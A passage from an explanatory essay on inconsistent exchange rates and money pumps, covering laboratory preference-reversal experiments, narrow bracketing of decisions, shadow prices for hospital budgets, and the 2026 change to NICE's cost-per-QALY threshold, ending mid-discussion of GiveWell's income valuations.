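Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, removed this bias by setting the trading price at the median of each group's answers. They divided 175 students at the University of East Anglia into groups of five or seven, who bought and sold the two bets described at the start of this section by answering yes or no to a series of possible prices. Each auction ran six times in a row. At the end, everyone chose between the two bets. Nobody exploited the participants' inconsistencies,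 and the experimenters carried out one decision picked at random.

| Prices used | Typical reversals, first round | Typical reversals, sixth round | Opposite reversals, first round | Opposite reversals, sixth round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling | 49 | 42 | 10 | 19 |
| Buying | 39 | 41 | 10 | 12 |

Six rounds of trading hardly affected the typical reversals, and total reversals rose slightly, from 59 to 61 with selling prices and from 49 to 53 with buying prices.

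Trading shrank the spread between people's buying and selling prices. The average spread fell from £1.46 to 53p for the long shot, and from 60p to 40p for the likely bet. Among the traders whose answers set the price, the remaining spread was too small to distinguish from chance.

A smaller spread between buying and selling prices can make a person easier to exploit. To run the pump on someone who prefers the likely bet, an adversary has to sell them the long shot at a price they will pay and buy the likely bet at a price they will accept. In the first round, the average participant would pay £3.93 for the long shot and accept £3.49 for the likely bet, so the adversary could make up to 44p. By the sixth round, these prices had fallen to £3.61 and £3.15, and the possible profit was 46p. The prices of the two bets had moved closer together, which reduced the exposure, but the narrower spreads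 roughly offset this. These averages include people who chose the long shot, so they are only a rough guide to what an adversary could have earned.

Loomes and colleagues suggest why trading might correct one habit and not the other. Someone who asks too high a price because they think they are haggling will sometimes miss a sale they wanted, and can learn from that. But someone who overprices the long shot because they focus on its £18 prize learns only the market price and whether they traded, and can't tell from either that they would rather have the likely bet.

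Other evidence is more favourable to markets. Peter Bohm asked Swedish finance students and bank employees to choose between 1,000 kronor in three months and 1,200 kronor in fifteen months. When the payments were hypothetical, between 62% and 81% of those who chose the earlier payment put a higher price on the later one. In a group of 32 students who bid real money in a single auction, only 15% did, and about as many made the opposite error. Real payments had not removed the reversals in Grether and Plott's experiments with gambles, so familiarity with this kind of decision may also have mattered.

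In *The Market*, List and Millimet (2011) found through field experiments with more than 800 people that market experience made their preferences more consistent. But in another experiment, with people aged 6 to 18 at a shopping mall, markets in which every buyer was irrational still reached the prices and quantities that standard theory predicts. Orderly prices are therefore poor evidence that the people trading are consistent. In a recent study of choices over time, Loomes and Li still describe the usual reversal between bets as common and its opposite as relatively rare.

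### Why ordinary life rarely punishes inconsistency

Loomes and colleagues argue that the experiments with enforced trades tell us little about everyday behaviour. Participants lose money within minutes of giving the answers that caused the loss, and can easily see the connection. Outside the laboratory, such transparent money pumps are rare except in confidence tricks. People probably avoid those by following simple rules, such as ignoring unexpected offers at the door or by email, rather than by making their preferences consistent.

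Someone who follows that rule is like Alice when she keeps the visitor away, except that the rule costs nothing. They can keep pricing the long shot at £5 and the likely bet at £3 indefinitely.

Competition protects them too. An adversary can make £2 from such a person only if nobody else can trade with them. If a rival offers the long shot for £4.50, the customer will buy from the rival, and another may offer more than £3 for the likely bet. Each rival gains by offering a better price than the last, until almost no profit remains. The customer is still inconsistent, but now trades near the market price rather than at the limits of what they would accept.

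Professional arbitrage keeps prices in line across markets, such as between two currency kiosks. But it affects ordinary consumers only through the prices they see, and they don't experience a loss that would show them their own inconsistency.

### What people learned from their losses

In the laboratory, people changed their behaviour when they could see that they were being exploited, and the change carried over to decisions that nobody could exploit. They had therefore learned more than how to avoid one form of exploitation, though it is less certain that they had become consistent.

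The doubt is about how people removed the inconsistency. A person who prefers the likely bet but prices the long shot higher can stop the money pump by raising the first price, lowering the second or choosing the long shot instead. The algebra of exchange rates gives no reason to prefer any of these repairs. In the experiments by Cherry and colleagues, people mostly lowered the price of the long shot. That removes the typical reversal, but it is the wrong repair for someone who chooses the long shot and already prices it too low.

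In auctions run by Loomes and colleagues, selling prices for the long shot fell more than any others, from an average of £5.39 to £4.14. Typical reversals became a little less common, but opposite reversals nearly doubled, so the falling prices had replaced one inconsistency with another. A better test of the enforced pump would use it on people who make the opposite reversal. People who had learned to be consistent would raise the price of the long shot or switch to the likely bet, while people who had only learned to distrust long shots would lower its price further and lose more money.

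Lichtenstein's student considered changing either his price or his choice to make them consistent, but he didn't like either option. To match his choice, he had to price the long shot at no more than 399 points. He said he wouldn't sell it for that and would only be lowering the price "to make myself look rational". He also considered choosing the long shot, but admitted he would be happier playing the likely bet. He understood the money pump and agreed that his answers were inconsistent, but he couldn't say which was wrong.

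## Losses from deciding two things separately

The people in these experiments lost money because someone traded with them. Inconsistent rates can also leave an agent worse off without an adversary or a cycle of trades, if the agent makes two decisions whose results add together.

### A sure gain and a risky loss

Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 paper, the source of the disease problem, contains a simple example. People read about two decisions and then make both.

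- They can gain $240 for certain, or take a 25% chance of gaining $1,000.
- They can lose $750 for certain, or take a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

Most people choose the sure gain and the risky loss. In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (2009), Rabin and Weizsäcker report that 73% of Tversky and Kahneman's participants chose this pair when the sums were imaginary, and 60% when the stakes were small but real. The table shows the combined results.

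| Options chosen | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain and risky loss | Gain $240 | Lose $760 |
| Risky gain and sure loss | Gain $250 | Lose $750 |

Together, the two options that most people reject leave a person $10 better off in each outcome. If the gambles are drawn separately, the popular pair may do better by luck. But its outcomes have the same probabilities as the other pair's and are each $10 worse, so nobody who wants more money has a reason to choose it.

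These choices involve two exchange rates between money and certainty. The risky loss is the risky gain with $1,000 subtracted from both outcomes, so the risk is the same. When choosing between gains, people give up $10 on average to avoid that risk, taking a sure $240 over a gamble worth $250. When choosing between losses, they accept the risk even though avoiding it would cost nothing on average, since the sure loss and the gamble's average loss are both $750. They pay $10 for certainty in one choice and give it up for nothing in the other, much as Alice bought an orange for 4 apples and sold one for 2. They lose money without anyone moving anything between the two contexts, because the same person receives both results.

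Economists call it *narrow bracketing* when a person evaluates each decision as if it were the only one. A person who brackets broadly compares the possible total outcomes of all the decisions together.

### Who is exposed to the loss

People in this example avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that a much smaller change in attitude is enough. For anyone who evaluates decisions one at a time and does not have constant absolute risk aversion, there is a pair of decisions, each between a gamble and a sure sum, in which they will choose a dominated combination. The gambles can be unrelated.

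A person's *risk premium* for a gamble is its average payout minus the smallest certain sum they would accept instead. Under the special kind, constant absolute risk aversion, this premium stays the same when the same sum is added to every outcome. Someone who would accept no less than $45 in place of a coin toss between $0 and $100 would accept no less than $1,045 in place of one between $1,000 and $1,100, a premium of $5 in both cases.

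To see why anyone else is exposed, consider a person who values each sum of money by its square root.

1. A coin toss pays $0 or $100. The roots are 0 and 10, which average 5, so the toss is worth a sure $25 to this person. Offered $26 instead, they take it.
2. Another toss pays $576 or $676, which is the earlier toss with $576 added. The roots are 24 and 26, which average 25, so it is worth a sure $625. Offered $624 instead, they keep the toss.
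3. They end up with $602 or $702. The opposite choices would have given them $624 or $724, which is $22 more either way.

The person's risk premium is $25 for the smaller sums and $1 for the larger ones. They pay to avoid the risk with the smaller sums, where avoiding it is expensive, and bear it with the larger ones, where avoiding it is cheap. The same construction works whenever the two premiums differ, and the loss can come as close as we like to the difference between them, which is $24 here. The proof doesn't require the person to maximise expected utility, only to prefer more money to less, to be able to compare any two gambles, and, for each gamble, to regard some sure sum as equal in value.

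This person's attitude to risk is not odd. They always dislike risk, but less so when the sums are larger, which is roughly what most experiments find. Their rate changes for the same reason as that of the agent with utility ln(*a*) + ln(*o*), which was safe because it compared whole holdings. This person's utility function is just as reasonable, but they apply it to each decision separately, ignoring the other. If they applied it to the totals, they would take both tosses.

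Constant absolute risk aversion gives protection because of the form of the utility function, which for someone who dislikes risk is

U(*x*) = −e^(−*rx*),

where *r* is a positive number. Adding a sum *w* to every outcome multiplies every utility by e^(−*rw*), which never changes the order of the options. An unrelated gamble held elsewhere has the same harmless effect. A related gamble may not. Suppose someone owns a ticket that pays $100 if a coin lands heads and another that pays $100 if the same coin lands tails. If they dislike risk, they may sell each ticket for $45 when they consider it alone, and so get $90 for a pair that was certain to pay $100. Rabin and Weizsäcker connect this kind of loss to the Dutch book theorem. With related gambles, anyone who decides separately is exposed unless they are indifferent to risk.

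Another of their results is that a person who considers the total can still choose a dominated combination if they also give even the slightest weight to each decision on its own, unless the person's risk aversion is constant.

### How many people decide separately

Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the original example with students and others at University College London, dividing every sum by 100, so the sure gain was £2.40. Of the 53 people who made both decisions for real money, 28% chose the dominated pair. The share was 34% among people who made the same choices for a flat fee, and 54% among those given hypothetical sums a hundred times larger. In a survey of the US public with the original dollar amounts, it was 66%.

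Other groups made a single choice among the four possible totals. Nobody in the laboratory chose the dominated total, and only 6% did in the survey. This is strong evidence that the mistake comes from deciding separately, not from an unusual taste in gambles.

Another of the survey's examples fits this explanation less well. It involved two decisions. The first was whether to accept a coin toss to lose $500 or win $600. The second was whether to lose $500 for certain or toss a coin to lose $1,000 or nothing. Refusing the first toss and accepting the second gives an even chance of losing $1,000 or breaking even. The opposite choices give an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $100. Half of the respondents chose the worse combination when they made two decisions, but 29% still chose it when they saw the totals. The economists say they have no good explanation.

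Someone can decide separately and still avoid this particular trap, so the figure of 28% doesn't measure how many people decide separately. Rabin and Weizsäcker estimated that share at about 89% by fitting a statistical model to the survey answers. The model makes the strong assumption that everyone has the same attitude to risk and either combines their decisions completely or not at all, but the broad conclusion doesn't depend on it. In two groups that faced the same options in different arrangements, joint decisions could explain at most a third of the choices, however much attitudes to risk varied. Education and mathematical skill made no significant difference to whether people decided separately.

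In the model, with sums ranging from a loss of $1,550 to a gain of $2,500, a typical respondent could be led to forgo about $183 in a single pair of decisions.

### Two budgets for the same goods

These experiments can show that someone is not combining their decisions, but they can't show that the person is deciding separately, because any answers to Tversky and Kahneman's pair would be consistent with that. Ellis and Freeman's *Revealing choice bracketing* (2024) describes a test whose results could contradict either account. About 300 students at two Canadian laboratories spent budgets on pairs of goods. In some rounds they had two budgets with different prices, and only the total from both counted. Some budgets appeared in more than one round. Someone who decides separately should spend a repeated budget the same way each time, whatever else is available, while someone who decides jointly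 should respond only to the totals they can reach.

In the shopping task, the goods were imaginary apples and oranges, and the experimenters paid

⅖ × (√apples + √oranges)²

dollars for the final basket. In one round, participants had 30 tokens for a shop where each fruit cost 3, and 24 tokens for a shop where an apple cost 3 and an orange cost 2. The table shows the best purchases for someone who considers each shop alone and for someone who considers both.

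| How the shopper decides | Shop with equal prices | Shop with cheap oranges | Total | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 5 apples, 5 oranges | 4 apples, 6 oranges | 9 apples, 11 oranges | $15.96 |
| Jointly | 10 apples | 12 oranges | 10 apples, 12 oranges | $17.56 |

A shopper who decides separately at each shop gets less of both fruits than they could for the same money. At the first shop, an apple costs the same as an orange. At the second, an apple costs as much as 1½ oranges. If the shopper bought 5 more apples and 5 fewer oranges at the first shop, and 6 more oranges and 4 fewer apples at the second, they would spend the same and gain one of each. An arbitrageur would make the same trade between the two shops, but the shopper could make it alone.

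In the giving task, participants divided money between two strangers. One budget had 10 tokens, each worth $1 to the first stranger or $1.20 to the second. The other had 16 tokens, each worth $1 to either. Someone who wants equality and treats the budgets separately might split each one evenly, so that the first stranger receives $13 and the second $14. Someone who considers the total can give all 10 tokens from the first budget to the second stranger, then give 14 of the other 16 to the first stranger and 2 to the second, so that each receives $14.

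Everyone whom Ellis and Freeman classified as deciding jointly in this task did exactly that. An observer who saw only the 14-to-2 split would think they didn't care about equality. When the results from two contexts are added together, an agent can behave very differently in each because it is tracking the total, so a difference in behaviour alone doesn't show that its values are inconsistent.

The portfolio task used the same budgets, but participants spent their tokens on assets that paid out on different rolls of a die. The next table shows which account best described each participant, after adjusting for how many patterns of choice each account allows.

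| Task | Separately | Jointly | In between | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio | 78% | 2% | 7% | 13% |
| Giving | 75% | 10% | 6% | 9% |
| Shopping | 67% | 27% | 5% | 1% |

Across all three tasks, 74% of people decided separately and 13% decided jointly. Under a stricter count, which includes only people whose choices fitted one account and not the other, 40–43% decided separately and 0–16% jointly, depending on the task. In the two-shop round described above, people who decided separately earned on average $1.67 less than they could have, and those who decided jointly earned 11 cents less.

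Telling people to look at both decisions hardly helped. In an online version of the portfolio task, Ellis and Freeman instructed some participants to examine both accounts first, and showed some of them the accounts side by side. Only 2 of 200 people decided jointly. When the accounts were on separate tabs, 28 people opened both tabs before choosing in each two-part round, and 21 of them still decided separately. Showing people the totals worked far better in the earlier experiments, which suggests that people have less trouble noticing the other decision than working out the combined result.

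### From risk to other values

The shopping and giving tasks show that losses of this kind don't depend on attitudes to risk. In *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices*, Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021) found that people also decided things separately when trading work for money. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to decode sequences of letters. One group chose between 15 sequences for $6 and 30 sequences for more. Another group had the same options, described as a fixed 15 sequences and $2 plus a choice about extra work for extra pay.

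People who saw the work described as totals wanted an average of $2.88 more to do 15 additional sequences, while those who saw it described as extras wanted $2.07. A third group, with no compulsory work, asked for $2.31 to do 15 sequences instead of none, which was not statistically distinguishable from $2.07. People who saw extras seem to have priced them as if the compulsory 15 didn't exist. The gap was smaller, $2.99 against $2.70, in a second choice with 15 more sequences in every total. Fallucchi and Kaufmann argue that the workers weren't sensibly saving mental effort, since the sums were as easy as 15 + 15. But each worker saw only one description, and nobody had to choose a dominated option. The experiment therefore shows that deciding separately changes the rate at which people trade work for money, but it doesn't show that these workers suffered a guaranteed loss.

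The theory carries over too, with a stricter condition. Ellis and Freeman and Fallucchi and Kaufmann each prove that separate and joint decisions about several goods always agree only if

U(*X* + *Y*) = U(*X*) + U(*Y*)

for any two bundles *X* and *Y*. In practice, this means that the agent trades the goods at fixed rates, however much of each it already has. A shopper who always counts an orange as 0.8 of an apple will buy only apples where the prices are equal and only oranges where oranges are cheap. They get 10 apples and 12 oranges without ever comparing the shops.

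A fixed rate can therefore protect an agent that has to make decisions separately, but the rate matters a great deal. A shopper who counts an orange as 2 apples will buy oranges in both shops and finish with 22 oranges and no apples. Nothing dominates this basket, because no other purchases yield as many oranges. Yet it pays only $8.80, while the dominated basket of 9 apples and 11 oranges pays $15.96. An agent that varies its rates sensibly with what it seems to have may make dominated choices and still do better than one that sticks to a badly chosen rate.

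It is hard to say how much people lose this way outside the laboratory. Rabin and Weizsäcker didn't try to measure how often such pairs of decisions arise. But they point out that a person who makes many decisions has a dominated total if even one pair of them is dominated, and that everyday decisions are usually further apart than two questions on a sheet of paper.

The losses also depend on the results being interchangeable. An apple from one shop is as good as an apple from the other, and a dollar gained offsets a dollar lost. A government that pays for several programmes from one budget is in a similar position, at least with its money. But suppose someone turns down $300 of overtime to attend a friend's wedding, and the next week gives up an ordinary evening with friends for $50. If we count only evenings and money, this looks like the separate shopper's mistake, because the opposite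 choices would have left the person with one free evening and $250 more, but those choices would also have meant missing the wedding.

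## Health budgets that pay different prices for a year of life

A hospital that pays for all its treatments from one budget can waste lives in the same way that the shopper with two budgets wasted fruit. Yudkowsky's example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* is an administrator named Robert, borrowed from an experiment on people's anger at anyone who prices a life. Robert has $100 million and a long list of options, including these:

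- $10,000 to train nurses in hygiene when inserting central lines, which would save about 100 lives
- $100,000 for a dialysis machine, which would save 3 lives
- $1,000,000 for a liver transplant for a boy named Johnny, which would save 1 life

Robert doesn't care about money, and he counts every life equally. The essay claims that if he saves as many lives as possible, he must act as if each life had the same price in dollars.

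### One price for every life

Suppose one department of the hospital spends $800,000 to save a life, while another turns down options that would save lives for $200,000 each. Moving the $800,000 to the second department would save four lives instead of one. By paying two prices, the hospital saves three fewer lives than it could have with the same money, even though nobody has exploited Robert.

The general argument works the same way. Say that option *i* costs *c*ᵢ dollars and saves *l*ᵢ lives, and that Robert can fund any fraction of an option and get that fraction of its benefit. If he funds option *i* and leaves option *j* unfunded, then

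*l*ᵢ / *c*ᵢ ≥ *l*ⱼ / *c*ⱼ,

because otherwise he could save more lives by moving a dollar from *i* to *j*. So every option he funds saves at least as many lives per dollar as every option he refuses. There must be a cut-off, λ, such that he funds everything above it and nothing below it. Options exactly at the cut-off get whatever money remains.

This cut-off is the *shadow price* of a dollar, which is the number of lives that one more dollar would save in its best remaining use. The price of a life is 1/λ. If the best option that still needs money saves one life per $500,000, then λ is 1/500,000, and Robert should fund an option only if

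*l* − λ*c* > 0.

The first term is the number of lives the option saves, and the second is the number the same money could save elsewhere. The dialysis machine scores 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, so Robert buys it. Johnny's transplant scores 1 − 2 = −1, so he refuses it, because the million dollars would save two other people. Robert can use the price of $500,000 to compare lives without believing that money is worth anything in itself.

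The price of a life rises with the budget, because Robert would work further down his list if he had more money. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, applies the same idea to funders who share a budget and judge each new grant against the best opportunity that still lacks money.

Robert may never think of a specific price for a life. If he funds everything that costs less than $500,000 per life and refuses everything above $600,000, with no options in between, his choices fit a price of $510,000 and a price of $590,000 equally well. He could make the same choices just by moving money around until he can't find a way to save more lives.

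### Options that cannot be divided

Real options often can't be funded in part. In one of the essay's examples, Robert has $4 million left and can't afford a $5 million option that would save 15 lives, so he spends the $4 million on saving 8. The essay argues that he still acts as if a life were worth $500,000, since he buys all the best options he can afford.

That isn't always true of someone who saves as many lives as possible. Suppose Robert has $10 million left and three options, none of which he can fund in part.

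| Option | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 million | 18 | $333,000 |
| B | $5 million | 13 | $385,000 |
| C | $5 million | 13 | $385,000 |

Option A is the best value, but buying it would leave him only $4 million, which isn't enough for either of the others. He saves more people by refusing A and buying B and C, which together save 26. No single price fits this choice, because any price high enough to justify B would also justify A. His prices are therefore inconsistent, even though no other choice would save more people.

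The problem shrinks as the options get smaller. If Robert buys the options in order of value for money and stops at the first one he can't afford, he falls short of the best possible result by fewer lives than that option would have saved. Here he would buy A and stop at B, and the shortfall would be 8 lives, fewer than the 13 that B would have saved. In a $100 million budget made up of thousands of small items, the shortfall would hardly matter.

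### Lives that count differently

Robert might also think that saving a 10-year-old matters five times as much as saving a 70-year-old. He would then move $100,000 from a programme that saves 8 70-year-olds to one that saves 2 10-year-olds, although this saves 6 fewer lives.

Suppose that in another part of the hospital he also moves money from saving 1 child to saving 2 old people. If he makes the first move once and the second move twice, he saves the same number of children as before and 4 fewer old people, which is the same mistake Alice made with fruit.

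He can avoid it by giving each group a fixed weight and paying one price per unit of weighted benefit. He will then pay five times as much to save a child as to save a 70-year-old, but nobody can rearrange his spending to save more people in one group without losing any in the other, except where options are lumpy. Paying different prices for different lives can therefore be consistent, as long as he uses the same weights for the patients who would lose from a decision as for those who would gain.

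### What England pays for a year of health

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges whether new medicines are worth buying for the National Health Service (NHS) in England. It measures their benefits in *quality-adjusted life years* (QALYs), which combine the length of life a treatment adds with its effect on quality of life. One QALY is a year in full health, or two years in a state valued half as much as full health.

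The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE medicines thresholds* describes a questionnaire that records a patient's problems with mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety or depression. A formula based on the views of the UK population turns each combination of answers into a quality score. NICE then divides the extra cost of a new treatment by the extra QALYs it provides. A treatment that costs £60,000 more than the existing one and adds 2 QALYs costs £30,000 per QALY.

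Since April 2026, NICE's normal upper limit has been £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, £5,000 higher than before. For ultra-rare diseases the range is £100,000 to £300,000. NICE justifies the higher range by the difficulty of developing and testing medicines for very few patients. A later section discusses whether this difficulty makes a year of life with a rare disease a different good.

Researchers at the University of York estimate that existing NHS care provides a quality-adjusted life year (QALY) for between £5,000 and £15,000. By that estimate, if the NHS gives up such care to buy a new medicine at £35,000 per QALY, it loses at least 35,000/15,000, or about 2.3, QALYs for each one it gains.

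| Price per QALY gained | QALYs displaced if existing care costs £15,000 per QALY | QALYs displaced if existing care costs £5,000 per QALY |
|---|---|---|
| £25,000 | 1.7 | 5 |
| £35,000 | 2.3 | 7 |
| £100,000 | 6.7 | 20 |
| £300,000 | 20 | 60 |

These losses fall on different patients from the gains, so the NHS could not make everyone better off by refusing the medicine. Whether the purchase is a mistake like Alice's depends on whether a year gained by one patient can make up for a year lost by another. By default, NICE's manual (2026) gives all QALYs equal weight, and it requires committees to consider the care that a new treatment might displace. By that standard, the purchase leaves the NHS with fewer years of health for the same money.

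The manual does allow exceptions for severe diseases, for which committees multiply the benefit by 1.2 or 1.7. The higher multiplier applies to patients who stand to lose at least 95% of their remaining healthy life, or at least 18 QALYs. It effectively raises the top price from £35,000 to £59,500 per actual QALY.

But severity can't explain the gap. A medicine that costs £59,500 per QALY displaces about 4 QALYs, at £15,000 each, for every one it provides. The severity multiplier counts that one QALY as 1.7, so the ratio of loss to gain is again about 2.3. Some of the displaced patients may be severely ill too, and the same multiplier should then apply to their losses, which makes the ratio higher.

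Existing care does not have a single price either. Edwards (2026), in *Why raising NHS spending on new drugs by 25%*, cites York research suggesting that £3 billion spent on preventing illness could provide 618,000 QALYs, about three times as many as the same sum spent on treatment. That is roughly £4,900 per QALY for prevention and £14,600 for treatment. The York figures estimate what the health service achieves with a little more or less money as it actually spends it. They are therefore not quite a shadow price in the strict sense, because the best remaining use of the money may provide a QALY for much less.

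### Who gains from the difference

Suppose a new medicine would provide 1,000 QALYs, and its manufacturer would supply it for £20 million. If the NHS will pay £35,000 per QALY, the manufacturer can ask for £35 million. The extra £15 million buys no additional health. If other NHS care provides one QALY for every £15,000, the extra spending displaces another 1,000 QALYs, raising the total displaced from 1,333 to 2,333.

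Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026) warn in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* that a higher threshold will let companies raise the price of medicines they would have supplied for less. NICE already recommends about 70 medicines a year and expects to approve 3 to 5 more, so the price rises may matter more than the additional approvals.

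Like the adversary in Alice's story, the manufacturer profits from a buyer's high rate. But Alice's adversary needed to trade at both rates, while the manufacturer only sells and never buys cheap years of health from the NHS. The NHS makes both trades itself when it gives up care that provides a QALY for £15,000 and spends the money on a medicine that provides one for £35,000. The manufacturer receives some of the money, part of which covers its costs, but nobody receives the lost years of health.

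The manufacturer also knows the lowest price it would accept, while the NHS does not. Rabinowicz's condition for a fair money pump rules out such an advantage. But the NHS could avoid most of the loss without this information by refusing to pay more per QALY than its own care costs.

A rebate scheme limits what manufacturers can gain by making them pay back a share of their sales, although the government has cut the rate for newer medicines from 22.5% in 2025 to 14.5% in 2026. Committees also limit these gains because they often apply a threshold below the maximum. They used one in the lower part of the old range, or below it, in most of the appraisals covered by ABPI's *Reviewing implementation in practice of the NICE Health Technology Evaluation Manual* (2025), an analysis by the trade association for British drug companies.

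Bean, Monteil and Hewitt provide some early evidence about the new range in *How have NICE committees applied the new cost effectiveness thresholds*. They compared 12 medicines approved since the change with 13 approved a year earlier. Four of the 12 were at the upper end of the range or above it, against two of the 13. The samples are too small to show that committees have moved up within the range. Prices can rise even if committees haven't moved up, because the middle of the range has gone from £25,000 to £30,000.

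### The dispute over the higher threshold

The UK government raised the threshold as part of a trade agreement with the United States. In *NHS patients and British businesses to benefit from historic changes* (2026), ministers say that British medicines will enter the US free of tariffs for at least three years, that companies will have more reason to invest in Britain, and that patients will get new treatments sooner. They also point out that the threshold had not changed for over two decades. By the time of the announcement, NICE had recommended two cancer medicines under the new range.

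Industry makes a similar case. According to *Time to emphasise the economics in health economics*, from the trade association ABPI, 46 medicines were delayed, launched only privately or not launched at all in the UK in a single year. The ABPI also argues that keeping the threshold fixed is illogical when other NHS services are becoming more expensive.

Vallejo-Torres and colleagues reply that the threshold should not follow inflation, because it is meant to reflect how much health the NHS can produce with its money. They put the cost of a QALY through existing care at about £13,000, well below even the old threshold. They also cite an estimate that the medicines the UK funded between 2000 and 2020 caused a net loss of about 1.25 million QALYs.

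For the new policy, they cite an estimate that an extra £1 billion a year spent on medicines would displace nearly 120,000 QALYs and lead to around 4,500 additional deaths. That implies a cost of about £8,300 per QALY. At £13,000 per QALY, it would displace about 77,000. Either way, the loss exceeds the gain, because £1 billion buys fewer than 29,000 QALYs at £35,000 each.

The total cost is uncertain. Wes Streeting, then health secretary, suggested in December 2025 that it would be around £1 billion. Karl Claxton, a health economist at York, expected the higher threshold alone to cost about £5 billion a year in the long run.

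Much of the dispute depends on whether new medicines and other care are linked contexts. The trade association says the extra money would not otherwise have gone to the NHS. If so, the medicines displace no other health care, and the comparison with £15,000 is irrelevant. But the health department told The Pharmaceutical Journal that until 2028/29 the money would come from a budget increase the government had already agreed. The department could have spent that increase on other care. Streeting promised not to cut services to pay for the medicines, but the health economist Ed Wilson points out that new money also has other uses, such as shortening waiting lists. Until 2028/29, at least, the economists have the better argument.

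The other defence is that the higher price buys more than health. If it also brings investment and jobs, the NHS isn't paying £35,000 for what it could get elsewhere for £15,000. The UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) accordingly treats the threshold as a matter of public policy and gives ministers the power to set it. *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*, from the health economics research organisation OHE, agrees that elected ministers should arguably decide how to balance health against other goals.

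This could make the two prices consistent, but the payment is poorly matched to the benefit, because a company receives the higher price for an eligible medicine whether or not it invests in Britain. The trade association mainly cites totals, such as the £17.6 billion that the industry contributes to the economy each year, but the relevant figure is how much of this depends on the threshold. NICE's chief executive, Jonathan Benger, told the *Financial Times* that there were better ways to support investment, according to Edwards.

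In November 2026, the trade association published its first data on the effects of the change and estimated that 15,000 patients per year could benefit (Marshall 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). Those patients are much easier to count than the people who will wait longer for an operation because the money went elsewhere.

### Decisions that still use other thresholds

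The new range applies only to NICE's technology appraisals, which mostly concern medicines. NICE asked the government to extend the range to clinical guidelines and to its separate programme for medical devices and digital products, and was still waiting for a decision when it introduced the change.

This creates a clearer inconsistency than the gap between new medicines and existing care, because the two limits may apply to treatments for the same patients. Suppose a medicine and an exercise programme would each give a group of patients 100 QALYs, at £34,000 per QALY for the medicine and £31,000 for the programme. An appraisal committee could accept the medicine, while a guideline committee using the old limit of £30,000 would reject the programme. Choosing the programme instead would save £300,000 and give the same people the same benefit, so the mistake is clear without weighing one patient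 against another.

The limit also depends on when NICE appraised a medicine. NICE doesn't routinely reconsider medicines that it rejected under the old range, though companies can ask for a new appraisal if they have a good reason, such as important new evidence. Before the range changed, NICE paused some appraisals that were nearly complete and said it would add £5,000 to whatever limit the committee had chosen, without asking the committee to discuss the medicine again.

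Ultra-rare diseases still have a separate range. Many respondents to the government's consultation complained of a "cliff edge" between the two systems. A medicine for a disease that just fails to qualify as ultra-rare has a top price of £35,000, or £59,500 with the largest severity multiplier, whereas the range for a disease that just qualifies starts at £100,000.

### An American estimate from the 1990s

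The best-known attempt to measure how many years of life a country loses by paying inconsistent prices began with *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), in which Tammy Tengs and colleagues collected estimates for 587 ways of preventing early death in the United States. Tengs and John Graham then took the 185 with national figures and asked how many years of life the same money could save if it went to the most cost-effective options first.

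Tengs described the results in a 1997 report for the NCPA, a policy think tank. The 185 measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. Spending the same sum on the most cost-effective measures would have saved 1,230,000, more than twice as many. The best plan funded every measure that cost less than about $600,000 per year of life and none that cost more.

The cost of saving a year of life varied enormously between programmes. Screening and treating black newborns for sickle cell disease cost $236 per year of life saved, while controlling radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million. Tengs calculated that moving $45,000 a year from emissions control to sickle cell screening would pay for screening the 20% of black newborns who were not being screened, and save 192 years of life. At $5.4 million per year of life, the plants' workers and neighbours would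 lose about three days of life in total.

Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, objects that much of this money was never being spent, so it could not be reallocated. Of the 185 measures, 90 were environmental, and the Environmental Protection Agency had never put 79 of those 90 into effect. Tengs said that the study had assumed no implementation for only 20 of the 185, so it must have treated at least 59 rules that didn't exist as if firms were at least partly following them. Tengs replied that, according to experts the researchers had consulted, firms might have taken some of these measures voluntarily. Heinzerling finds it hard to believe that firms would spend so much without a law requiring it.

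Some measures also appeared more than once with different cost estimates, including emission controls at phosphorus plants, which appeared five times. The study counted only years of life, so it ignored the nonfatal illnesses and damage to nature that environmental rules also prevent. Nobody can tell from the published figures how much of the gap would remain after correcting these problems.

Even where the money was real, it didn't come from one budget. Tengs counted every cost to society, whether a government, a company or a patient paid it. If a phosphorus plant stops controlling its emissions, its owners keep the savings unless the government taxes them and spends the money on blood tests for newborns. The study shows how far prices differed in the United States. Robert can correct his mistake by moving a number from one line of his accounts to another, but gaining the 638,000 extra years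 of life would have required new laws as well as better calculations.

### GiveWell's two ways of valuing income

Charitable donations are easier to move than health budgets. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, compares programmes in different countries by how much good they do per dollar. NicoT (2024), a researcher at Founders Pledge, pointed out in the post *We should value income doublings equally across time and place* that GiveWell and Founders Pledge both valued extra income in two incompatible ways.

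The difference lies in a number called η (eta), which measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. The benefit of doubling an income *c* is proportional to

*c*^(1 − η).

Both organisations assumed an η of 1 when comparing people in different countries, which means that doubling anyone's income is worth the same. When comparing the present with the future, they used at least 1.59, and Nico argues that the true figure was about 1.87. At that value, doubling a large income is worth less than doubling a small one. Since people will probably be richer in the future, this reduces the value of later benefits by about 2.6% a year.

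The post illustrates the conflict with a charity that treats children for parasitic worms. In Madagascar, where the average income is about $500, doubling a $2,500 income would count for about 30% as much as doubling an average one. (The formula gives closer to 25%.) But in Côte d'Ivoire, where $2,500 is the average income, doubling it would count for as much as doubling a $500 income in Madagascar.

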